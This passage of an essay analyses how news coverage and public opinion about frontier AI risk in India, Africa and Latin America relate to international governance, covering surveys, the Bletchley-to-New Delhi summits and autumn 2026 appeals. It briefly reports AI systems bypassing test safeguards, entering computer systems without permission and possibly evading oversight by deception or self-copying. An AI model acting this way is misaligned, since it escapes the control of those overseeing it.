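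Nigerians were the most likely to think that AI would make society better, followed by Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians, while Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic. GZERO Media gives no national figures for the fear of losing control of AI. Nigerians may fear this less than Americans do, but a person can expect AI to improve health care and still worry that nobody will be able to switch it off.

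CARMA's survey for 2026 let people in 19 countries choose as many risks as they liked from a list. On average across those countries, about two in five chose AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight and half chose cybercrime, according to Sanchis. Only about one in five chose AI that makes biological or chemical weapons easier to create, which is closer to catastrophic risk in the strict sense. As in CARMA's news analysis, a lack of human oversight need not mean catastrophe.

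Hampson and colleagues found that trust in AI fell as its level of ability rose, from 51% for systems built for narrow tasks to 46% for AI that matches people on most tasks and 40% for superintelligence. People who distrust superintelligence may fear extinction, or may just expect it to give wrong answers.

An earlier study by Bode and colleagues (2024) compared ideas about weaponised AI in India, France, Japan and the United States. The fear of such weapons is related to the fear of losing control of AI but distinct from it, since an army can keep full control of its autonomous weapons and still use them to kill people.

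American pollsters have been asking whether AI development should slow down since at least 2023. In a YouGov poll that July for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 72% of American voters preferred to slow it down and 8% preferred to speed it up. Pollsters could ask Indians or Brazilians the same question if they first checked whether each person had heard of AI.

### When coverage and opinion differ

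CARMA compared the emotions about AI in news coverage with those its survey respondents reported. In 2025 the media overstated the public's excitement in most of the 19 markets surveyed but understated it by 14 percentage points in Saudi Arabia, according to Middle East AI News.

Signals of trust in the coverage fell between 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the share of people who named trust as their strongest feeling about AI rose from 28% to 33%. More than a third of people were also at least somewhat comfortable with autonomous weapons, despite overwhelmingly negative coverage. Neither result would be likely if people simply absorbed the tone of the news.

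CARMA's comparison is a commercial study with several weaknesses. Analysts judged whether an article conveyed trust, while survey respondents chose one emotion from a list, so a gap between the two percentages means little. The changes over time are more informative, but only for all the markets together. The survey included 300 people in Brazil, and with samples that small, a change of less than about 7 points could easily be chance.

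Sanchis also gives two conflicting explanations for the rise in public trust. One is that companies' messages about AI as a "trusted partner" are getting through, and the other is that people are judging AI by their own experience, regardless of the headlines. The data cannot show which is right.

### Whether news shapes these views

Agenda setting would mean that the amount of news coverage affects how important AI's dangers seem. Indian newspapers report harm from AI less often than American ones, so Indians would hear less about it and worry less. A hopeful tone could also reduce worry by suggesting that AI is mostly good. The same explanation might apply to Latin America, where Brazil had a larger share of negative AI articles than Argentina in 2023 and a more worried public in 2025.

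Germany is hard to explain on this account, because Germans were much less concerned than Americans even though European news mentioned existential risk more often than North American news. In India and Kenya, about half of adults did not say they had heard anything about AI, so articles about it can hardly have shaped those adults' views directly.

Readers may also influence what newspapers publish. Editors can see which stories attract readers, and a business daily whose subscribers own IT shares has good reason to write about AI profits, so public hope about AI may lead to more hopeful coverage. Worried people may also seek out worrying articles, which would produce a link between reading and concern even if the articles changed nobody's mind.

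Other causes could affect opinion without involving the news at all:

- **Age.** Older people were much more concerned than younger ones in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico. Pew found no statistically significant age gap in India, Kenya or Nigeria, so their young populations probably do little to explain the low concern there.
- **Income growth.** People whose living standards have risen may expect new technology to bring further gains. This fits India, but South Africa's economy has grown slowly for years and its people were still less concerned than Americans.
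- **Trust in government.** In Argentina 47% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 23% of those who were mainly concerned. Trust may calm people's fears, or cheerful people may give favourable answers to both questions. Nigerians combined low concern with modest trust in their own government.

### How researchers could separate the causes

Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers India, Brazil and South Africa, for which the same team also has data from 2022. The study notes that the samples are independent and reveal only general trends. Because each survey questioned new people, the data cannot show who changed their mind.

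A better design would interview the same people at least twice and record what they read. Researchers could then estimate two equations:

later concern = a × earlier concern + b × earlier reading

later reading = c × earlier reading + d × earlier concern

Here "reading" is the number of articles about AI's dangers that a person has read. If b is large, reading tends to come before a rise in concern, as the agenda-setting account predicts. If d is large, worried people go looking for such articles. Something else, such as losing a job to AI between the two interviews, could still cause both the reading and the concern.

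Random assignment solves that problem. Researchers could send one group of Hindi readers a month of news that includes articles on loss of control, and send another group the same news without them. If 20% of the second group would call loss of control a serious risk, the researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group, nearly four times CARMA's Brazilian sample, to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 25% in the first group.

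Newsrooms can also take part in experiments. In an American study that Gary King and colleagues published in 2017, 48 mostly small outlets ran articles on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks, and discussion of those subjects on social media rose afterwards. Indian or Brazilian outlets could do the same with AI, though researchers would also have to interview people who don't post online.

Researchers could run a cheaper test using the warnings of September 2026. If a pollster was interviewing Indians about AI that month, they could compare people who answered just before Dario Amodei's essay of September 12 with similar people who answered just after it. Age, income and trust in government would barely change in a few days, so they could not explain a sudden rise in concern. The comparison would measure the combined effect of newspapers and social media, and it would not show whether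 the concern lasted.

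## Who takes part in the governance of frontier AI

India, Kenya, Rwanda and Chile endorsed the main statement at each of the four global AI summits between 2023 and 2026. The 2023 and 2024 statements warned of catastrophic or severe harm, but the 2026 statement did not contain the word "risk". In autumn 2026, some governments issued two new texts about keeping frontier AI under human control. Kenya, South Africa and Sierra Leone each signed one of them. India and the Latin American countries were not original signatories of either.

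### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Six of the countries were from the three regions: India, Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intended or not. They listed problems of control among the possible causes but did not mention extinction. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

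At the leaders' session of the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed on a text about safety science. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists no participants from India, Africa or Latin America. Ministers from 27 countries signed a second text the next day, including those from India, Chile, Mexico, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but Brazil did not sign.

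The ministers were more specific about the danger than the governments at Bletchley had been. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed that AI could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to people trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to work out thresholds for such risks before the next summit, in France. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists innovation and inclusivity as equal goals with safety in its title.

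France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Its closing statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, covered access, work and energy use but set no thresholds for severe risk. Fifty-eight countries initially endorsed it, including India, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. The United States and Britain refused, and British officials complained that the statement did too little on national security and global governance.

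Both countries did endorse the New Delhi Declaration a year later, along with 88 others, the European Union and a UN fund for rural development. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has sections on access to computing power, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. Its section on "secure and trusted AI" acknowledges only that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. The word "risk", singular or plural, appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain that word or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times.

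The New Delhi summit was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that the world had accepted Narendra Modi's vision of AI, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. India, Africa and Latin America supplied 6 of 28 countries at Bletchley (21%), 6 of 27 at the Seoul ministers' session (22%), 12 of 58 in Paris (21%) and 23 of 90 in New Delhi (26%). Their share hardly changed while the summits' content changed a great deal. The lists of countries therefore give little support to the idea that poorer countries joined and pushed safety off the agenda, although developing countries elsewhere in Asia also joined. Three African governments had signed the Seoul text on severe risks without apparent difficulty.

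Other explanations seem at least as good. The host drafts the agenda, and both France and India wanted to attract investment. A text that 90 governments can accept, including those of the United States, China, Russia and Iran, will usually be weaker than one that only 28 have to accept. The United States also changed its position after the Trump administration, which opposed the earlier emphasis on safety, took office in January 2025.

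### Bodies open to more countries

Summit hosts choose whom to invite, so a country missing from a declaration may not have had the chance to sign. In September 2024, an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General looked at how many countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Seven countries, all of them rich, had joined every one, and 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had joined none.

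That number is now out of date. Of the 193 UN members, 90 support the New Delhi Declaration, which leaves 103. Nigeria, South Africa and Argentina are among those 103 but had joined earlier initiatives, so at most 100 countries are still outside every initiative. But endorsing the New Delhi Declaration gave governments no say over how companies test their most capable models.

The UN General Assembly created two broader bodies in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence and serve in a personal capacity for three years. At most two may have the same nationality. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They include the Brazilian computer scientist Teresa Ludermir, several African researchers, and B. Ravindran of IIT Madras, who was one of the sceptics in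 India's September debate about extinction. Researchers from these regions can therefore take part in arguments about catastrophic risk through the panel, but their governments do not get a vote on it.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, open to every UN member. The UN General Assembly scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in November that the dialogue gives every country a voice and that the panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor the panel can make binding rules, and the Assembly restricted both to non-military uses of AI. They therefore cannot take up the use of AI in systems that control nuclear weapons, one of the dangers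 Guterres described in the same speech.

Two smaller arrangements deal more directly with frontier models:

- **The International AI Safety Report** grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the writing, and an advisory panel of government nominees comments on drafts. Thirty countries nominated members for the first full edition in January 2025, including India, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. South Africa and Argentina did not. A second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.
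- **The network of AI safety institutes** connects government bodies that test models. Kenya was the only one of its ten founding members in November 2024 from any of the three regions. India announced its own AI Safety Institute two months later. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Commenting on a report takes only a few knowledgeable people, but testing requires computing power, engineers and companies willing to hand over their models. A seat in the network would not automatically give Kenya any of these.

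### The texts of autumn 2026

*Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders expressed concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. The count doesn't separate leaders who feared losing control of AI from those worried about jobs or false information.

Finland and Norway published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. The signatories pointed to AI systems that had bypassed test safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. They wanted companies to submit models to mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help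 verify compliance and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed an appeal by world leaders for global oversight of frontier AI models. The leaders said that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which answers a common African objection. No Indian or Latin American leader was among the original signatories, though others could still sign. Hindustan Times covered the appeal for Indian readers in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

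On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron held talks with around 50 participants in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Some of them signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the same text under another title, lists nine governments as signatories, though early reports counted six. Sierra Leone is the only one from India, Africa or Latin America. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

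The signatories of Macron's Paris Call promised to develop a common framework for testing frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and "loss of control". Developers agreed to build ways to shut down models within their control, which excludes open-weight models that people have already downloaded. They did acknowledge the danger of users removing safeguards. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French group CeSIA objected that the text has no means of enforcement.

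Countries that did not sign could still benefit, because the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a shared public repository and to clarify who is responsible when large-scale damage crosses borders. A regulator in Brasília or Lagos could read the results but not insist on a test of how a model behaves in Portuguese or Hausa.

The table compares the six texts. "Latin America" here means the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries.

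| Text | Countries | From the three regions | Severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | India; Brazil, Chile; Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Catastrophic harm, problems of control |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | India; Chile, Mexico; Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Chemical and biological weapons, evading oversight |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | 58 at first | India; 4 Latin American; 7 African | No thresholds or warning of catastrophe |
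| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | India; 10 Latin American; 12 African | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 at first | Kenya, South Africa | Unauthorised access, keeping AI under human control |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 | Sierra Leone | Loss of control, weapons of mass destruction |

Argentina is on none of these lists. The three regions' share of signatories fell to about a tenth in the two latest texts, but there were so few signatories that two or three more governments would have changed the share a lot.

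On November 23, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged all UN members to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He called the spread of AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". allAfrica carried those words to African readers in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint from the UN's own news service. Guterres has no power to make governments negotiate, and he leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue the deadline.

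The Bridgetown participants linked safety and development more closely than earlier summits had. They urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, argued that a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. By this argument, chips and training are necessary for safety as well as useful for growth. But a government can accept the chips and still do little about testing. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's transport ministry said the main message was that AI should be human-centric and well governed, with its benefits shared more evenly.

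### What governments in these regions ask for

African Union ministers endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. It presents AI mainly as a way to speed up development in fields such as farming, health and education, and recommends that members invest in data, computing power and skills. The dangers it emphasizes include bias, lost jobs, disinformation and damage to African cultures and knowledge. It does not give catastrophic risk similar attention. The Kenyan and South African presidents went well beyond the strategy when they signed the September appeal.

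The leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia, issued a separate statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, and asked for rules that respect national sovereignty and give poorer countries fair access to the technology. These requests are more about who makes the rules and who benefits than about limiting the most capable models. As Mithun MK complained in *The Pioneer*, the group's 2026 declaration contained no restraint on frontier development either.

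India's position at home is less one-sided than the New Delhi Declaration suggests. In November 2025 its electronics ministry published AI governance guidelines that list loss of control among the main risks, along with malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security. The guidelines also include the principle of "innovation over restraint" and recommend relying on existing laws for now. Indian officials had therefore considered loss of control three months before they hosted the summit, but the declaration left it out. They may have judged that 90 governments would not agree on it, or that it would distract from access to AI.

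Brazil's government has focused on the power of large technology companies and on building national capacity. Its AI plan for 2024 to 2028 provides about R$23 billion. President Lula has repeatedly argued that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of billionaires. In December 2024 the Senate passed a bill that sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses, including certain autonomous weapons. Most of the bill's provisions concern rights, such as protection from discrimination.

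### Whether government positions match the press

No study appears to have tested this by coding official texts and news from the same country in the same way. Even a close match between the two would not show whether ministers influenced editors, editors influenced ministers, or both responded to the same economic hopes.

News coverage and the government's position seem to match most closely in India, where the New Delhi Declaration covers many of the same topics as hopeful newspaper stories about growth, skills and access. The match weakened in September 2026, when columnists in *Business Standard* and *The Pioneer* asked for capability thresholds and talks on a pause, while India did not join the Finnish and Norwegian appeal at its launch.

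Brazilian newspapers and officials seem to have had different concerns. Hernandes and Corsi found that coverage focused on companies and products, with little discussion of digital colonialism, but concentrated foreign power is one of Lula's main themes. Newspapers and officials were closer on deepfakes, since the newspapers covered the electoral court's rules on them.

Argentina is on none of the six lists, which fits the hostility to AI regulation that Azzara found on Argentine news sites in 2023. But the same sites published bleak predictions about humanity's future, and President Javier Milei, who took office that December, opposes most regulation on principle, so his government would probably have stayed away whatever the press had written.

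The presidents of Kenya and South Africa called for human control of frontier AI, although researchers have found little coverage of the danger of losing that control in African news up to 2024. Coverage may have increased since then, or both presidents may have acted on advice from diplomats and scientists, with hardly any public debate at home. Comparing Kenyan and South African newspapers with Nigerian ones in the weeks around September 21 could help test these explanations, because Nigeria's president was not among the original signatories.

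## Whether the difference in coverage weakens the legitimacy of frontier-risk governance

Sparse coverage of catastrophic risk probably harms the legitimacy of frontier AI rules less than it seems to. Governments have joined treaties that many of their citizens had never heard of, and American newspapers seldom explain the danger either. The more serious problem is that people in Lagos or Lima may first hear of the rules when they lose access to something, without knowing why the rules exist.

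### What makes rules legitimate

An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules, and in the sociological sense if people accept that it has that right. Indians might trust an agency run by five rich countries even if it had no right to govern them, or ignore a UN body even if it had treated every country fairly.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people taking part in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from decisions that solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedures in between, such as their openness and accountability. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly separates procedures from outcomes. It notes that one could argue that international AI rules are democratically legitimate only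 if the process of making them is open to democratic influence.

Suppose American and Chinese officials secretly agreed to stop the training of a dangerous model, and so prevented a disaster. Nigerians would benefit as much as anyone, but they would have had no say and no way to check what the officials had done.

News coverage affects acceptance most directly. It also affects participation, because people cannot press a minister on an issue they have never heard of, and it can improve procedures a little when reporters expose a company that wrote its own safety test. Coverage cannot make the rules work, but people can learn from it whether they do. This matters more for frontier risk than for most areas of policy, because success means that a disaster does not happen. Voters cannot see a prevented disaster the way they can see a new road, but they would notice a withdrawn chatbot or a higher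 price for chips.

### The argument in steps

The case that sparse coverage weakens legitimacy runs as follows:

1. Rules on frontier AI affect people everywhere.
2. People accept such rules only if they know about the danger.
3. They learn about the danger from the news.
4. News in India, Africa and Latin America seldom explains it.
5. Acceptance there will therefore be weak.

Rules on frontier AI would affect everyone, but unevenly. A limit on training would bind a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, and people elsewhere would notice it mainly through prices and access. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argued in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome* that some countries in the Global South could matter more directly, because companies might train powerful models in data centres there or hire local workers to rate a model's answers, and local developers could adapt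 models that anyone can download. Adapting downloaded models has become a more realistic route to dangerous AI since 2023 because those models have improved so much.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that people accept only rules whose purpose they know. India joined the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, in 2002, yet when Anthony Leiserowitz and Jagadish Thaker surveyed Indian adults in late 2011, 41% had never heard of global warming or answered "I don't know". Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and colleagues found that, in Brazil and four other countries, people who trust their own country's institutions also tend to trust international ones. Many people therefore seem to judge international institutions without knowing much about what they do.

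Such acceptance may not last once the drawbacks appear. Most African governments accepted the World Trade Organization's patent rules in the 1990s with little public debate. When patents then kept HIV drugs expensive, governments and campaigners in South Africa, Brazil and elsewhere fought back, and in 2001 trade ministers declared that the rules should not stop countries from protecting public health. Abungu and colleagues cite this dispute as an example of how the narratives that Southern countries adopt can change the way a treaty works. They ask what would happen if these countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development.

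People may also learn about AI from WhatsApp, films or chatbots, and ministers get briefings from diplomats and scientists. But newspapers may still matter a great deal to the small group of people who influence policy. So the extinction debate in India's English-language press in September 2026 could affect the government's position even if it reached few voters.

News coverage of AI catastrophe is scarce in North America too, so if acceptance of frontier-risk governance required an informed public, American acceptance would also be in doubt. However, Americans are much more likely than Indians to have heard of AI at all.

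Sparse coverage therefore implies that acceptance of frontier-risk rules in these regions would depend heavily on trust in governments, and could collapse if the rules became expensive before anyone had explained them. It doesn't by itself show that acceptance would be weak.

### Whether frontier risk distracts from present harm

Some critics see frontier risk as a concern of rich countries that draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that a society's vulnerability helps determine what counts as an existential risk, so AI could threaten communities in the Global South without any superintelligence. *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion article in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, argues for confronting the ways AI already excludes people before turning to its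 threat to humanity's future. It gives the example of software that rejects the single names many Tuareg people use.

Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, makes a related criticism of promises about AI. Birhane told the AI Now Institute that some African governments had accepted the claim that AI would "leapfrog" the continent into prosperity, and that governments should demand sound evidence of benefits. In an earlier UN talk, *AI For Good* (2024), Birhane warned that faith in technical solutions diverts attention and resources from the root causes of social problems. This demand for evidence counts most against the hopeful business stories that fill Indian and African news. If it also applies to warnings about AI, the model escapes of 2026 are evidence that companies can lose control of AI in tests, but not that extinction is likely.

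Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published the best test of whether talk of extinction distracts people in 2025, using experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments in India, Africa or Latin America. The experiments also measured opinions, while critics are often more concerned about research money and officials' time, which are easier to use up than public concern.

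Rachel Adams, the South African who wrote *The New Empire of AI*, warns that AI could deepen inequality between countries. In UN Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism*, she said fair governance requires research and policy led by Africa and the rest of the "Majority World". Such work can also address frontier risk. Adams and Cecil Abungu, who has written extensively about catastrophe, both worked on *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025).

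### Catastrophe as a shared danger

Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) described six dangers: economic decline, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and mass death. They consider mass death particularly unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor received most of its benefits. National laws would offer little protection, because people can get around a block on a foreign chatbot and its servers may be abroad. Abungu and colleagues therefore want Southern governments to act now to influence how companies develop these systems.

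On this view, excluding a country is wrong because its people would face a deadly risk without having a say in it. This holds whether or not they have read about the risk, so the US government could not justify excluding Kenya by pointing to sparse coverage there.

Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, accepts that frontier risks are "legitimate concerns" but questions who decides what safety means. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026), she distinguishes what a model can do from what happens when institutions use it. A model can pass every frontier test and still cause deaths in a place where nobody tested it. For instance, the UN's scientific panel has found that machines mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

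Testers could examine both kinds of risk, and Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union that would pool scarce experts. But the choice would still be hard, because a team of ten engineers that spends a year testing medical translation into Hausa has less time to check whether the same model helps people make biological weapons.

In its 2025 call for research fellows, ILINA asked for work on how to make Southern governments "more concerned" about existential risk. This treats their low concern as a mistake to correct. Anyone who believes the people most exposed to AI should define its harms would want to hear those governments' reasons before trying to persuade them.

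### Inclusion as a condition of workable rules

Before the Bletchley summit, Sumaya Nur Adan set out the arguments on both sides in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*. The case for starting with a few countries is that small groups reach agreement faster, most of the risk comes from a few countries, and their rules can spread. The OECD's minimum corporate tax eventually drew in more than 130 countries. But Adan argued that AI capabilities also spread, so a single country that allowed people to publish software useful for designing biological weapons could endanger all the others. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) likewise suggests that the strongest argument for wider involvement may be that the rules have to be global to work.

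Adan also blames exclusion for the failure of an investment agreement and an anti-counterfeiting treaty. This evidence is weak, because countries inside the negotiations ended both. France left the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting treaty in 2012 after street protests across Europe. The tax example supports inclusion better than Adan's account suggests. Kenya and Nigeria initially refused to join the deal, and African governments then won a UN vote to negotiate a separate tax convention. Adan warns that countries left out of AI talks might likewise form competing groups.

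In *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), Marie-Therese Png describes a "paradox of participation", in which poorer countries gain representation without any shift in money or decision-making power. Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the UN, told the AI Now Institute that technology companies are always present in policy discussions, and that Meta had helped draft national AI strategies in African countries such as Nigeria. Okolo wants Southern governments to learn more from each other. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, the Paraguayan digital-rights group TEDIC calls civil society's role at the AI summits "largely symbolic".

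Png wants governance to also cover patents, minerals, labour and infrastructure ownership. Negotiators who waited for agreement on all of these would probably be too late to regulate the next generation of models. They could start with frontier testing and give Southern members a vote on which harms and languages the tests cover. Png also points to proposals for comparable national standards instead of one universal standard, which would make a narrow first agreement easier to accept.

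### Three explanations for sparse coverage

Editors who publish little about catastrophic risk may have considered the argument and rejected it, never come across it, or found it plausible but less urgent than other news. Interviews and an experiment could help distinguish between these explanations.

| Explanation | What editors would say | Effect of a good briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Informed rejection | They can state the argument and explain their doubts | Little change, or more sceptical articles |
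| Lack of information | They have not met the argument | More coverage |
| Other priorities | They find the danger credible but distant | Little change until a local event makes it relevant |

There is some evidence for each explanation. In Ahram Online's *Fear is a privilege*, the digital anthropologist Payal Arora argues for optimism that takes account of risks, because policy based on fear prevents experiments. Her view is close to informed rejection, as is B. Ravindran's argument that there is no clean path from AI to extinction. An organiser of AI safety courses in Nigeria wrote in *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People* that most participants had never encountered the subject in this form. This is one organiser's impression, though people who join such courses probably know more about AI than their neighbours. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* found that African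 governments put adoption of AI before its governance, which fits the third explanation, but it adds that Africa is not unique in this.

Indian newspapers quickly published editorials on AI risk in September 2026, which suggests that they had no settled objection to the subject and needed a reason to cover it. Researchers could learn more by briefing 20 randomly chosen newsrooms out of 40 and counting the articles all 40 publish over the next six months. They could also check how often the same outlets cover other remote dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

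Each explanation has different consequences for legitimacy. If people have considered the danger and rejected it, strict rules would override their judgement, and more information would not solve that. If they have never heard of it, news coverage can help. If they have more urgent needs, negotiators may have to offer something that meets them, such as computing power or help with testing. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) try to avoid a conflict between safety and these needs by presenting spending on safety as a way to support lasting development.

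### What climate coverage suggests

Indian newspapers have already covered climate change, another global danger that began mainly in rich countries. In *Dividing climate change*, Billett (2009) examined 248 articles published in four national English-language dailies between January 2002 and June 2007 and interviewed 15 environment writers. The sample averages about one article per newspaper per month, although it excludes opinion pieces and articles without a climate term in the headline.

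All 247 newspaper articles that discussed whether rapid climate change was happening said it was, and 98% of them attributed it to human activity. But of the 156 articles about responsibility, 76% assigned it to developed countries. None of the articles about cutting emissions called for the same action from every country.

The Indian newspapers accepted that climate change was dangerous, but 61% of the 67 articles that mentioned the Kyoto Protocol called it bad for India, even though it required no emissions cuts from India. Convincing Indian editors that AI could cause a catastrophe, or exempting Indian companies from a treaty's limits, might therefore not win their support for the treaty.

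India remained in the Kyoto Protocol despite critical newspaper coverage, and in 2016 it joined the Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own target. The newspapers' position closely matched the government's, so they may have followed official policy more than they shaped it.

The argument over blame also applies to AI. Indian environmentalists spoke of "carbon colonialism", much as critics of technology companies now speak of data colonialism. Blaming outsiders hid differences within India. Of 125 articles that mentioned responsibility inside the country, only 33 noted that some Indians emitted far more than others, and 20 called for emissions cuts in India. Newspapers that blame only Californian companies for AI's dangers could similarly overlook Indian conglomerates that build data centres or officials who buy unreliable systems.

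The comparison with climate change fails in other ways. Climate change had visible effects in India, and 44% of the articles based their certainty on changes such as melting glaciers and disrupted monsoons. Articles about its impacts peaked after the floods of 2005. India has no such local evidence of loss of control over AI, and the closest events have been breaches at American companies. Blaming foreigners is also more accurate for frontier AI, which a few companies build, than for emissions, which India was quickly adding to. Rules on frontier models would cost India less today than burning less coal, though they might limit its options later.

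Reporters covering diplomacy can overlook even a well-known danger. Development Alternatives complained in *Climate Coverage in the Indian Media* that the few Indian stories about the 2012 climate summit in Doha concentrated on the negotiations and neglected warming itself. Reporters at an AI summit could just as easily report how many parties signed a statement without explaining what the signatories fear.

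### Remedies in journalism

Training reporters would help only where they lack information. No published trial appears to have measured whether training increases or improves coverage of catastrophic AI risk. Nine of the 15 Indian climate writers tried to keep up with scientific research, yet 12 said that the countries that had polluted for fifty years could not escape their responsibility. So better-informed reporters may write more accurately about the danger and still oppose the rules. Organisations that want more public concern could also damage trust by paying for such training, unless they named themselves as funders and invited sceptics to speak.

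Local experts would give reporters someone to call about warnings from San Francisco. The New Delhi summit produced a Global South network for trustworthy AI, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). In Africa, reporters could turn to Orembo's institute, which wrote in Research ICT Africa's *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit* (2025) that superintelligence raises "existential questions about maintaining human control". Some local experts will dismiss the danger, as Ravindran did, but readers would hear the argument from people who know their country. Nobody seems to have measured whether such networks change who appears in the news.

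Translation could reach people the English-language press misses. The University of Cape Town's summary of *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) calls for public campaigns on AI literacy and for safety tests in at least 25 African languages. Newsrooms would probably find a short text more useful than a full translation of the International AI Safety Report, which runs to hundreds of pages. The Indian government's Hindi explainer on AI is a good model because an editor can print it the same day.

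Gary King's experiment with American outlets showed that publishing articles on a subject can increase public discussion of it. It did not show that a translated summary would lead editors to publish anything. Researchers could test this by releasing summaries of several risk reports, each in a random selection of languages such as Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Yoruba. For each language, they could then compare how many articles followed the reports that had a summary in that language and the reports that did not.
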